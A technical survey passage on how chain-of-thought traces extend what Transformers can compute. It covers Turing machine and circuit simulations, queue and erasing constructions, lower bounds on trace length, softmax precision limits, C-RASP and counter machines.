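Both upper bounds come from the reverse simulation, in which a Turing machine simulates the Transformer. For the time bound, the machine stores all keys and values on its tapes. It runs n + t(n) forward passes, and each pass reads at most n + t(n) stored key-value pairs. For the space bound, it stores only the generated tokens and recomputes everything else, which takes logarithmic extra space because a forward pass is in TC0.

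| Generated tokens | What suitable weights can do | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | No known gain | Logarithmic space |
| Proportional to n | Recognize every regular language; solve everything a Turing machine can in linear time | Linear space, and time close to n² |
| Proportional to n² | Decide whether a directed path connects two points in a network | Space n², and time close to n⁴ |
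| Any polynomial in n | Solve everything in P, the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time | Exactly P |

Generating only logarithmically many tokens doesn't help, because the model stays inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had left open whether it would. Li and colleagues show that at constant precision the model stays inside AC0.

For regular languages the number of tokens is n + 1, one for each state of the automaton after the first and one for the verdict. Linearly many tokens are not enough for all context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets, unless there is a way to parse them in roughly n² steps. The best known method takes about as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices.

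In the last row, Transformers of this kind with polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P. Such exact matches are rare in this field. The computation can be large, since generating n³ tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens takes a billion forward passes.

### Traces that don't follow a Turing machine

Li and colleagues instead let each token record the output of one gate in a Boolean circuit. For the formula ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) AND 1, the trace is 0, 1, 1, 1, which lists the outputs of the first AND, the NOT, the OR and the final AND. To generate each token, the model needs the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs in the sequence. The position vectors contain this information, so the model can fetch the inputs by attention and combine them in the feed-forward network. With T tokens, a Transformer of constant depth and precision can evaluate any circuit with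 T gates.

Keeping the precision constant requires vectors with a number of entries proportional to log n, because each vector has to contain the addresses of the gates. Each input length also needs its own set of position vectors, because a circuit handles only one input length. With polynomially many tokens, the construction therefore goes beyond P to a class called P/poly, which contains some problems that no Turing machine can solve. Simulating a Turing machine this way is slightly less direct, since a run of t steps becomes a circuit with about t log t gates.

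In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked whether traces could look like ordinary written mathematics. They studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, and did all arithmetic modulo a prime p so that each number fit in a single token. They proved that, unless TC0 = NC1, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and vectors of polynomial size can answer these tasks directly at every length. They then constructed Transformers that solve both tasks by writing out the working.

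For arithmetic, each line of working carries out one operation and copies the rest. Modulo 7, the expression (2 + 3) × (4 − 1) becomes 5 × (4 − 1), then 5 × 3, then 1. For linear equations, the model writes out Gaussian elimination one variable at a time. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, with five attention heads per layer and vectors whose size doesn't depend on the length of the problem. Copying the unchanged parts makes these traces much longer than a list of changes. An arithmetic expression of length n can need about n² tokens, and m equations in m variables about m³.

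Feng and colleagues use building blocks similar to those of the diff construction. One attention operation copies from the single earlier position that meets a condition, which corresponds to searching for the latest write. Another averages over all positions that meet a condition, which corresponds to adding up moves. Feed-forward layers multiply, select between cases and implement lookup tables. Unlike the proofs above, theirs works with ordinary softmax attention, but the size of the weights may grow polynomially with n, so a fixed set of weights covers inputs only up to some length.

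Feng and colleagues extend the result to dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into overlapping subproblems and stores the answer to each. To find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, for example, one records for each number the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there, which may skip numbers. The entries are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, so the answer is 3. Each entry depends only on the input and earlier entries, so a model that writes them in order can look up whatever it needs. They prove that Transformers can generate the full chain of entries for a broad class of such problems. For one of them, testing whether a grammar generates a given string, they prove that a model of fixed depth and polynomial size can't answer directly. That result also depends on an unproved conjecture, since grammar testing is as hard as any problem in P.

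### One machine, with weights set by hand

The simulation theorem produces weights for one machine at a time, and a person who knows the machine's rule table can write them down. Most of these weights hardly depend on the machine, because the Transformer adds up moves and searches for the latest write in the same way for every machine with the same number of tapes. The rules mainly affect the feed-forward network at the end. For example, swapping 0 and 1 in the increment machine's rules for the state carry is enough to get a Transformer that subtracts 1 from a positive binary number.

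A single Transformer could run any program given in its prompt if its feed-forward network stored the rule table of a universal Turing machine. Such a machine takes a description of another machine as part of its input and simulates it. The Transformer would still need enough numerical precision for the length of the run and a context window that holds the whole trace.

The simulation theorem involves no training and, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, doesn't imply that a model can learn to use its intermediate steps well. Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues studied that question experimentally. Without intermediate steps, Li and colleagues' models needed great depth or failed altogether on tasks such as circuit evaluation and repeated squaring. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on enough worked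 solutions learned to produce complete ones and remained accurate on somewhat longer inputs. Both groups chose the task and supplied the steps to imitate, so their models had to learn a particular procedure rather than a general way to run programs.

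## The cost of a trace in precision, memory and tokens

A trace of diffs needs only one token per machine step, but the model's window and precision have to grow with the length of the run. If a two-tape machine runs for a million steps and uses a thousand tape cells, the model needs a window of about a million tokens and 20 bits to number them, although the machine never stores more than a thousand symbols.

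Several later constructions reduce the window or the precision but use more of another resource. Li and Wang use the window as a queue. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) deletes finished parts of the trace. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) moves some of the steps into repeated layers. The table extends a comparison by Li and Wang. In it, k is the number of tapes, K is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers, and L is the number of times a looped model applies its layers per token. The last two columns give values for a million steps and a thousand cells. All entries omit constant factors.

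| Construction | Bits per number | Window | Total tokens | Window in the example | Tokens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffs: Pérez and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal | log t | n + t | t | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Stacks as fractions: Bhattamishra and colleagues | unlimited | n + t | t | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Circuit gates: Li and colleagues | constant, but vectors of size log t | t log t | t log t | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ |
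| One queue: Li and Wang | constant | s | t · s | 10³ | 10⁹ |
| Several queues: Li and Wang | constant | s | t · s^(6k/K) | 10³ | 2 × 10⁶ for K = 120 |
| Diffs with erasing: Yang and colleagues | log t or log s | s | t | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| Several queues with loops: Zhou and Lu | constant | s/L | t · s^(8k/K)/L | about 30 for K = L = 32 | 10⁶ |

### One queue in place of a tape

At every step, a queue machine removes the oldest symbol from its queue, looks up a rule for that symbol and the machine's current state, and appends one new symbol at the other end. It has no moving head, but it can simulate a Turing machine by keeping the tape in the queue, marking the cell where the head stands, and repeatedly passing the whole tape through.

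A left move is awkward because the cell to the left has already gone past. The machine can solve this by always holding back one symbol before appending it. In step 6 of the increment run on 1011, the state is carry, the head is on cell 4, and the rule is to change the 1 there to a 0 and move left. At the start, the queue contains cells 1 to 4 and the machine is holding the blank from cell 5:

| Queue step | Reads | Appends | Now holds |
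|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1: 1 | cell 5: blank | 1 |
| 2 | cell 2: 0 | cell 1: 1 | 0 |
| 3 | cell 3: 1 | cell 2: 0 | 1 |
| 4 | cell 4: 1, with the head mark | cell 3: 1, now with the head mark | 0, the new symbol for cell 4 |
| 5 | cell 5: blank | cell 4: 0 | blank |

The queue now contains 1010 with the mark on cell 3, which is the correct tape.

A Transformer can simulate this machine using one token per queue step to record the appended symbol and the new state. The queue loses one symbol and gains one at every step, so its length never changes and the oldest symbol is always the same number of tokens back. The model therefore doesn't have to search or add up moves. In Li and Wang's construction, the position encoding gives a score of 2 to the token at the right distance, 1 to the current token and 0 to every other token, and hard attention reads the token with the highest score. The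 feed-forward network then applies the rule table.

Early in the run, the text may be shorter than the queue, so there is no token at the right distance and attention falls back on the current token. Each token includes a bit that alternates between 0 and 1 along the text so that the model can detect this. The queue lengths are even, so a genuine match is an odd number of tokens back and has the opposite bit. If the bits are equal, the model has read its own token and treats the symbol as a blank.

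Nothing here requires large numbers, so the precision and the number of weights stay constant. The window needs to hold only the queue. According to Zhou and Lu, Li and Wang's earlier paper on the one-queue construction also proved a converse, so constant-size Transformers with a window of s(n) tokens solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve with s(n) tape cells. The size of the window therefore corresponds to memory, much as the number of tokens corresponds to time.

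The drawback is that the trace needs many more tokens. After a left move, the marked cell is at the back of the queue, and the machine has to go through nearly the whole tape before reading it again. Incrementing a 1,000-digit number of all 1s involves about a thousand left moves, so the trace takes about a million tokens instead of 2,002 diffs. This is close to copying out the whole tape after every step, except that only the latest copy has to stay in view. In the million-step example, the trace could reach a billion tokens.

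"Constant" also needs a qualification, because the distance to the oldest symbol depends on s(n). Someone therefore has to know the memory bound in advance and set the position encoding for each input length. Li and Wang don't count this as a change to the model, because the encoding is not a trained weight. They list an encoding that adapts to an unknown memory bound as an open problem. Zhou and Lu cite a 2026 paper by Li, Mao and Teng that uses no position encodings.

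### Several queues of growing size

The one-queue machine is slow because it has to pass over the entire tape to reach one cell. Li and Wang's improvement keeps the symbols near the head in short queues and the distant ones in long queues.

As in the proof of Bhattamishra and colleagues, the tape becomes two stacks, and moving the head takes a symbol off one and puts it on the other. Each stack is split into levels of queues that grow by a constant factor. For 1,000 cells and ten levels, the factor is 2, and the levels hold 4, 8, 16, up to 2,048 symbols. A new symbol goes into the smallest level. When a level is full, half of its contents move to the next larger one, which may then overflow in turn. An empty level refills from the next larger one.

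A transfer involving level i takes time proportional to 2ⁱ, since the queues at that level must make a full rotation. But every transfer leaves the smaller levels half full, so at least 2ⁱ⁻¹ stack operations come before the next transfer at that level. Each level therefore adds a small constant number of queue steps per operation on average. With m levels, the size ratio between successive levels is s^(1/m), and the average time per machine step is also s^(1/m).

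Each level needs three queues, two for the contents and one as a buffer during transfers. A machine with k tapes has 2k stacks of m levels each, so it needs 6km queues, and the Transformer uses one attention head for each queue. With K = 6km heads, the overhead per machine step, s^(1/m), equals s^(6k/K). Two tapes and ten levels need 120 heads, such as ten in each of twelve layers, and for s = 1,000 the overhead is 1,000^(1/10), or about 2.

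This figure omits large constants. All ten levels add a similar number of tokens per machine step, so the true total per step is probably in the tens. The window is also closer to 2,000 tokens than 1,000, because the largest buffer in this layout has 2,048 places.

The vocabulary is a worse problem. Each token records the symbols appended to all the queues, so with three symbols and 120 queues there are at least 3¹²⁰ possible tokens, or about 10⁵⁷. The feed-forward network has to apply a rule table of the same size. Even 24 queues, which would reduce the slowdown factor per step only from 1,000 to about 32, need a vocabulary of 282 billion tokens. Li and Wang note that current language models have thousands of heads across their layers, and that K = 6,000 queues would keep the factor at 2 for any memory up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells, but the vocabulary would then have more than 10²⁸⁰⁰ entries. Their theorem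 is correct, because K is fixed while the input grows, but it doesn't describe a model that anyone could build. Writing the symbols as separate tokens would keep the vocabulary small but make the trace 120 times longer. The rule table would remain, although a network that handled each level separately might avoid most of it.

The attention pattern is more relevant to practice. Each head reads a single position at a fixed distance, and the distances grow geometrically, roughly 2, 4, 8 and so on. With full attention, a million-token trace of diffs takes about 500 billion comparisons per head, because each token is compared with all earlier ones. With geometric distances, producing a token takes the same small number of lookups however long the text is. Li and Wang note that LogSparse Transformers (2019) and PowerAttention (2025) already use similar patterns, and they conclude that general computation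 does not require the quadratic number of comparisons in full attention. Their result holds for weights set by hand, and they leave open whether training would produce weights that use such a pattern.

### Erasing finished steps

A system can delete old tokens instead of arranging the trace so that they stop mattering. In PENCIL, the model structures a piece of working like a function call, writing a call marker, the working, a separator, the answer and a return marker. As soon as the return marker appears, a fixed rule outside the network deletes the working and the markers, leaving only the answer after the earlier text. Calls can be nested.

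The answer may itself begin with a call marker. The new call then replaces the old one, so a long calculation can proceed in stages. In the million-step example, the model could write 1,000 diffs, copy out the current contents of the thousand cells, delete the old diffs and continue from the copy. The copies add 1,000 tokens to every 1,000 steps, so the model generates about two million tokens in total, but the text never exceeds about 3,000. Yang and colleagues use such calls to prove that a fixed Transformer can simulate any Turing machine while generating a number of tokens proportional to t and keeping the text length proportional to s. Up to constant factors, both are the best possible for a simulation that writes down every step.

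Precision still has to grow, because the model has to locate tape cells. Li and Wang's comparison gives log t bits, whereas *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* gives log s. Log s seems more plausible, because the model never has to distinguish positions in a text longer than a multiple of s. In the example, this means 10 bits instead of 20.

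Erasing also extends the range of problems a Transformer can solve. An ordinary trace of polynomial length can only solve problems in P, but with erasing the number of steps can be exponential while the text stays short. Yang and colleagues tested this on evaluating formulas with quantifiers, such as "there is an x such that for every y ...", a problem as hard as any that a machine can solve with polynomial memory. The usual method tries both values of each variable in turn. Erasing reduces the trace from every branch of the search to the current branch and the results of finished ones. For ten variables, the longest text fell from 151,661 tokens to 649. On 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of values makes a formula true, it fell from 13,804 to 2,507.

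*PENCIL* also trained small Transformers on such traces. At ten variables, models with ordinary traces were right on 50% of the 3-SAT problems, no better than guessing, and on 73% of the quantified formulas. With erasing they were right on 100% of both. A model with 25 million parameters solved 97% of five-house versions of Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. The instances are small for ordinary software, since ten variables have only 1,024 assignments. The ordinary traces were limited mostly by their length, and erasing removed that obstacle. The training data came from programs that ran the search and inserted the markers, so the models didn't have to discover what was safe to delete. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines the same rule with an external memory that the model can consult.

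### Moving steps into repeated layers

Looped Transformers can use fewer tokens by carrying out several machine steps per token. Zhou and Lu modify the queue construction to apply the same layer L times per token. Each pass carries out one queue step, and the model writes only every L-th state.

Each pass can read only what the same pass stored at earlier tokens, so the construction requires every queue length to be one more than a multiple of L. For example, if L = 3 and the queue has seven places, the symbol that the machine needs at any step was appended six steps earlier. That is exactly two tokens back, so the same pass stored it. With eight places, the symbol would be seven steps back, or two tokens and one pass, and the model couldn't reach it.

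For the million-step example, two levels of queues and 32 passes per token work well. The queue lengths are then 33 and 33² = 1,089. Since 1,088 queue steps take 34 tokens, the window has to hold only 35 tokens. Each machine step takes about 32 queue steps, which fit into one token, so the trace again has about a million tokens, ignoring constant factors.

The model still carries out about 32 million queue steps and still stores on the order of a thousand symbols, in the cached vectors of its 32 passes, so this saves neither computation nor memory. The trace shows only one state in 32, and Zhou and Lu note that its visible length therefore no longer measures how much serial computation the model has done. They also suspect that such a model would be hard to train, because ordinary training on text gives no feedback about the hidden steps, but they ran no experiments on this. Their proof also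 assumes that the input is already in the cache in the right arrangement, and they don't show that reading a prompt in the normal way would put it there.

### Running real programs

A Turing machine needs a thousand steps to reach a cell a thousand places away, whereas an ordinary processor goes straight to a memory address. Attention can also go straight to a distant position, so a Transformer doesn't have to imitate the Turing machine's movement from cell to cell.

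*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives each line of a program its own group of attention heads. All the groups fetch the values their lines need in parallel, and the feed-forward network keeps only the values for the line being run. The model then writes out the changes to memory bit by bit. A step that changes one memory word of w bits takes 2w + 4 tokens, or 68 tokens for a 32-bit word, however far apart the addresses are.

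Some groups have built working versions of this idea. In 2023, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* described weights that let a looped Transformer run a simple instruction set, with the program and its memory in the input. In March 2026, Percepta's *Field Notes* announced a Transformer that contains a computer and runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. Percepta's published code compiles programs into weights and speeds up the search through the trace.

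The speed-up works because each attention head uses keys of only two numbers, which makes every key a point in a plane. The key that best matches a query is always a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form around all the points. A program can keep the corners in order and find the right one by repeated halving, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million keys instead of a million. This makes a trace of millions of steps practical without shortening the window, although the whole trace still has to stay in memory.

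Other projects insert a computer into an existing language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, and one that compiles a file system. *LM2* itself adds layers to such a model that run a second, separately trained network, whose output enters the context as ordinary tokens. All of these projects write the relevant weights with a compiler, as in the simulation proofs, instead of training a model to execute programs. The results show that the constructions also work as software.

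### How short a trace can be

A trace can need fewer tokens than a Turing machine needs steps. A Turing machine must read all N bits to decide whether they are all 1, but one attention head can decide this without any trace, by looking for a 0. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines which problems do need long traces.

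They assume hard attention that reads a single position, with a fixed number of layers and heads. Otherwise they are generous: the vectors may grow with the input, the position encoding is arbitrary, and each input length may have its own Transformer. They found that long traces are unavoidable for several common problems:

| Problem | Shortest possible trace, up to constants | Known trace |
|---|---|---|
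| Parity of N bits | N | Running parities, N tokens |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | at least N | The whole product by Fourier transform, N log N tokens |
| Median of N numbers | N | The lower half of the numbers in order |
| Whether a path connects two points in a directed network with E edges and V points | E log V | Breadth-first search, E log V tokens |

The proof that parity needs N tokens has to show that fewer tokens aren't enough even though the position each head reads can depend on the entire input. Because of this dependence, the proof can't rely only on the fact that every bit matters and each head reads one position. The same argument would wrongly imply that checking whether all bits are 1 also needs N tokens.

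The proof works by fixing some of the input bits in advance. For any Transformer of this kind, one can fix a small fraction of the bits, say 5%, so that every vector in the model depends on only a constant number of the remaining ones. Each trace token then also depends on a constant number of bits, and fixing those bits too determines the token. If the trace is much shorter than the input, doing this for every token fixes only another small fraction of the bits. The whole trace and the answer are then determined while most of the bits are still free. This can happen for the all-1s problem, since a single 0 determines the answer. But parity isn't determined until every bit is known, so its trace can't be that short.

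A regular language either is in AC0 and needs no trace, or needs a number of trace tokens proportional to N. If pause tokens replace the running parities in a trace for parity, no polynomial number of them is enough, although an exponential number would be.

Amiri and colleagues also trained Transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits, shortening the trace by keeping only every k-th running parity. Training succeeded for k up to about 3, although the theory allows any constant k. In another experiment, small models that multiplied binary numbers of up to 16 digits without a trace failed mainly on the middle digits of the product, which depend on the most input digits, while models with the N log N trace succeeded at all lengths. On parity and multiplication, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini wrote traces whose length was at least proportional to that of the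 input.

These bounds are worst-case and depend on the type of attention, since averaging attention with ideal weights can compute parity without a trace. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any other model of attention allows traces for these problems that are much shorter than the input and learnable in practice.

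## Softmax attention, rounding and very long inputs

Most of the constructions so far use hard attention. Language models in practice use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, and they round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer. Both differences make it harder to fetch a single symbol from a long trace.

### How averaging blurs a lookup

Suppose one token holds the symbol that the model needs, and its score is 10 higher than the score of each of the other n − 1 tokens. Softmax gives the right token the weight

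e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1),

where e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

| Tokens in the text | Weight on the right token | Weight on all the others together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.688 | 0.312 |
| 100,000 | 0.181 | 0.819 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022 | 0.978 |

If the right token holds a 1 and the others hold 0s, attention returns the number in the middle column. The model can round this number to the correct symbol as long as it is above one half, which is true up to about 22,000 tokens. The number falls as the input gets longer because each wrong token has a tiny weight and there are more of them.

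A larger gap between the scores keeps softmax attention close to hard attention on longer inputs. Moritz Brösamle and Stephan Eckstein show in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that softmax weights differ from hard-attention weights by at most 2n · e^(−β) in total, where n is the number of tokens and β is the gap between the best score and the next best. By this bound, a gap of about 19 is enough to keep the error below 0.01 for a million tokens, and a gap of about 26 is enough for a billion.

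These gaps are modest, but the gaps in the hard-attention constructions are far smaller. In Merrill and Sabharwal's layer-norm hash, the scores for cells 999 and 1,000 differ by about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so incrementing a 1,000-digit number with softmax would require multiplying the scores by roughly 10¹³. The multiplier also has to grow with the input's length, so no single set of weights works for every length.

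### C-RASP, a language for counting

Although averaging is bad for lookups, it is useful for counting, because attention that gives every token the same score returns the exact fraction of tokens that have some property. In 2024, Andy Yang and David Chiang built a small programming language, C-RASP (Counting RASP), on this operation. Kraus and colleagues describe it as the standard formalism for decoder-only Transformers with softmax attention.

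A C-RASP program computes a truth value or a whole number at every position of the text, using only that position and earlier ones. It has four ingredients:

- Q_a is true at a position that holds the symbol a.
- #[φ] is the number of positions so far, including the current one, where the condition φ is true.
- Programs can add counts and constants, and compare the results with <, = and >.
- AND, OR and NOT combine conditions.

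For example, this program checks that no a comes after a b:

#[Q_a AND #[Q_b] > 0] = 0.

On the string aaba it computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | a | b | a |
| #[Q_b] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q_a AND #[Q_b] > 0 | false | false | false | true |
| Number of true entries so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole condition | true | true | true | false |

The value at the last position is the answer, so the program rejects aaba.

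The language has no expression for "the token three places back" or "the latest write to this cell". Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that it also can't compute parity without a trace. They use the language mainly to predict what models learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs, which a later section covers.

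A Transformer that runs a C-RASP program must compare counts exactly. Attention returns each count divided by the text length n, so a difference of 1 between two counts becomes 1/n. The theory therefore adds step units to the feed-forward networks. A step unit outputs 1 for any positive input, however small, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary units can approximate a step arbitrarily closely up to any given length, but longer texts require steeper slopes.

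### Counter machines in place of tapes

Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, simulate a counter machine, which avoids the search for the latest write. A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters that hold whole numbers. At each step it tests whether each counter is zero or positive, adds a fixed amount to each, and moves to a new state. Marvin Minsky's 1961 work implies that such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can.

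Each token of the trace names the transition that the machine has just made. The last token then gives the current state, and the model can work out each counter by counting tokens:

counter = starting value + Σ (amount the transition adds) × (number of times it occurs in the trace).

The order of the earlier transitions doesn't matter. In a tape trace it does, because a later write replaces an earlier one.

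Take the task of deciding whether a string of a's and b's has an even number of a's. The machine puts the number of a's in a counter x and has two transitions. "Take" applies when x > 0 and subtracts 2. "Accept" applies when x = 0. For the input abaaa, which has four a's, the trace has three tokens:

| Trace so far | x | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 4 − 2 · 0 = 4 | take |
| take | 4 − 2 · 1 = 2 | take |
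| take, take | 4 − 2 · 2 = 0 | accept |

With three a's, x goes from 3 to 1 to −1. No transition applies to −1, so the machine stops without accepting. In C-RASP, the test x > 0 is written as #[Q_a] > #[Q_take] + #[Q_take], without a minus sign because the language has only addition.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this route covers every language over a one-letter alphabet that a Turing machine can recognize, such as the strings of prime length. The same holds for letter-bounded languages, in which the letters come in blocks in a fixed order. One example is the language of strings with i a's, then j b's, then k c's, where k = i · j. In both cases the letter counts determine the whole input, and the model can start its counters from them. For letter-bounded inputs, a condition like the one in the aaba example also checks the order of the blocks.

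### Why counts are not enough for all inputs

C-RASP with a trace cannot recognize palindromes. A program retains only a fixed number of counts from the text so far. After 50 letters, each count is between 0 and 50, so a program with five counts can distinguish at most 51⁵, or about 345 million, beginnings. A palindrome checker must distinguish all 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, strings of 50 letters over a two-letter alphabet, because each has a different mirror image. More counts raise the limit, but for any fixed number of counts, long enough palindromes have too many possible beginnings. A longer trace doesn't help, since the model computes every trace token from the same counts.

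A program can recover the order of the letters if it has some information about positions. Jiang and colleagues add a relative positional encoding, which here is a fixed list of pairs of positions. At position j, the model can restrict a count to the earlier positions i for which (i, j) is on the list. The Transformer does this by adding a constant to the attention scores of those pairs.

The list uses the length of the text as a code for the input. The pair (i, j) is on the list if the i-th digit after the first 0 in the binary form of j is 1. For example, 43 is 101011 in binary, and the digits after the first 0 are 1011, so position 43 is paired with positions 1, 3 and 4.

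Suppose the input is 1011. The model appends filler tokens and checks after each one whether the positions paired with the current position are exactly those that hold a 1. The check passes when the number of paired positions that hold a 1 and the total number of paired positions both equal the number of 1s in the input. This happens when the text is 43 tokens long, and the model then writes a marker. It does the same for each of the other letters. The markers' positions are numbers that encode the whole input, and the counter machine can start from them. With this list, which is the same for every Turing machine, C-RASP with a trace can recognize every language that a Turing machine can.

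The encodings in most ordinary models depend only on the distance between two tokens, whereas this one depends on the binary digits of a token's position. The construction is extremely slow. An input of n digits needs a text of at least about 2ⁿ⁺¹ tokens before the simulation starts, which is over two million for 20 digits. The counter machine adds more delay, because it has to store a tape as one large number and change it by adding and subtracting fixed amounts. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that the number of steps can be exponential in the running time t of the Turing machine. The precision, which is logarithmic in the length of the text, is then proportional to t. The theorem therefore settles what softmax Transformers can compute with unlimited time, but gives little information about what they can compute efficiently.

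Jiang and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch to write counter-machine traces for five arithmetic tasks: primes, powers of two, divisibility, greatest common divisors and multiplication. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole trace was right. The table gives the range of accuracies over the five tasks.

| Input format | Up to 100 symbols | 101 to 200 | 201 to 300 |
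|---|---|---|---|
| Unary, no position encoding | 99.9–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.7–100% |
| Binary, with the paired positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, no position encoding | 64–95% | at most 0.4% | 0% |

The pattern fits the theory, but these tests are easier than the task names suggest. The unary inputs were random strings of letters, which almost never have the required block form in tasks with two or three letters. The binary traces can't have followed the theorem's construction, which would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ filler tokens for a typical 100-digit input. Position information made a large difference on these binary tasks, but the results don't show that the models learned the simulation.

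### Growing the model with the logarithm of the text

Brösamle and Eckstein instead keep the fast simulation, which uses about one token per machine step, and let the model grow. They build a hard-attention Transformer in which nearly every internal number is −1, 0 or 1, then convert it to softmax attention.

In this design the model stores positions as binary digits, one digit per vector entry, rather than as fractions such as 3/7. Numbering a million tokens takes 20 entries. Two different positions differ in at least one digit, so their scores differ by a fixed amount before division by √d_key, where d_key is the length of the query and key vectors. With d_key = 64, the gap after division is at least 1/8. Multiplying queries and keys by 13 multiplies the scores by 169 and widens the gap to about 21, which is enough for a million tokens. The layer-norm hash needed a factor of about 10¹³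 for a text of only 3,000 tokens.

Finding the head and the latest write takes more layers than before. After every r diffs, where r is the number of binary digits in a position in the text, the model writes out the head's position on the tape in binary. To find the current cell, it starts from the last head position it wrote out and adds the moves since then, one per layer. It then finds the latest write to that cell by binary search, which also takes about r layers. For texts of up to a million tokens, r is 20, and doubling the length adds one to r.

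Softmax and rounding still introduce small errors, which could build up from layer to layer. To prevent this, an extra feed-forward network after each attention layer moves any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number. Errors therefore don't accumulate as long as each layer's error stays below 1/4. The network can be small because it has only three values to restore. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the number of possible values grows with the text, so such a network would have to grow too.

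By the theorem for full traces, for a Turing machine M and any T, there is a softmax Transformer that produces M's output on every input of length at most T on which M halts within T steps. The Transformer's depth and width are proportional to log T, and the number of tokens it uses is proportional to the input length plus the number of steps M takes on that input.

The theorem for summarized traces replaces the time bound T with a memory bound S. As with PENCIL, the model writes a segment of diffs, then a summary of the machine's current state and tape, and continues from the summary alone. Each segment's length is proportional to that of the summary it starts from, so writing the summaries increases the total number of tokens by at most a constant factor. The model's depth and width are proportional to log S, regardless of the running time.

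The required precision is very low, because the mantissa (the leading digits of a floating-point number) has a constant size and only the exponent grows. An attention weight of one millionth is about 2⁻²⁰, and the exponent 20 takes five bits to write. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also show how to obtain the binary positions from rotary position embedding (RoPE), the encoding in many current models, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

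These results are about expressivity, but they suggest adding layers to a model that fails on long traces, whereas the earlier logarithmic-precision proofs suggest using more precise numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein tested both remedies by training small models to imitate a search algorithm on hard Sudoku puzzles. A 6-layer model learned the algorithm well with summaries. With full traces of up to 16,384 tokens, the same model failed well before the lengths it had trained on. Increasing the depth to 8 layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

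A larger model with summaries, trained only on Sudokus that need at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which take between one and nine million tokens. The summaries let it solve these without longer segments, because hard Sudokus need more steps than easy ones but no more memory. Sudoku is a single task, and the researchers caution that Transformers are hard to train on finite automata, which their theorems also cover.

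### One fixed model on inputs of every length

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, ask whether a single Transformer with fixed weights and precision can give a Turing machine's output on every input on which the machine halts. The model may write any trace. They prove one kind of negative result for rounded numbers and another for exact numbers.

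With rounding, the model fails on every non-converging machine. A machine is non-converging if there are strings x, y and z such that the inputs xyz, xyyz, xyyyz and so on all give different outputs. The binary-increment machine is non-converging because it turns 1, 11 and 111 into 10, 100 and 1000, and so on. So no fixed model of this kind can add 1 to binary numbers of every length.

The proof shows that the model can no longer count the 1s once the input is long enough. Suppose it stores numbers to two decimal places, so that 2π becomes 6.28. If RoPE rotates a vector by 0.01 radians per token, the angle returns to its starting value after 628 tokens, and a token 100 places back has the same encoding as one 728 places back. A very long row of 1s therefore contains many tokens that attention cannot distinguish.

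Rounding also affects softmax. In the proof's version of the arithmetic, the smallest positive number is 0.01 and anything above 100 counts as infinite. If a group of more than 10,000 tokens look identical and their exponentials round to 0, they contribute nothing. Otherwise each exponential is at least 0.01, so their sum exceeds 100 and becomes infinite, and dividing by infinity gives every token a weight of 0. In both cases, adding another 628 ones changes nothing.

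This argument applies to each layer in turn and to each generated token. Past a certain length, the model generates the same trace and answer for a row of 1s and for a row 628 digits longer, but the correct answers differ.

With two decimal places, the proof guarantees failure after about 6.3 million digits per layer. With seven, the figure is about 6 × 10²¹ per layer. A model could fail much sooner, but this argument alone doesn't show that it will. The exact figures depend on the overflow rule and the arithmetic used.

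### How little one token counts in a long text

The results for exact numbers measure how much one token can affect the output. Take two texts of n tokens that differ in a single token, which is not the last one. Qiao and colleagues prove that the model's final scores for the next token differ by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the model but not on the text.

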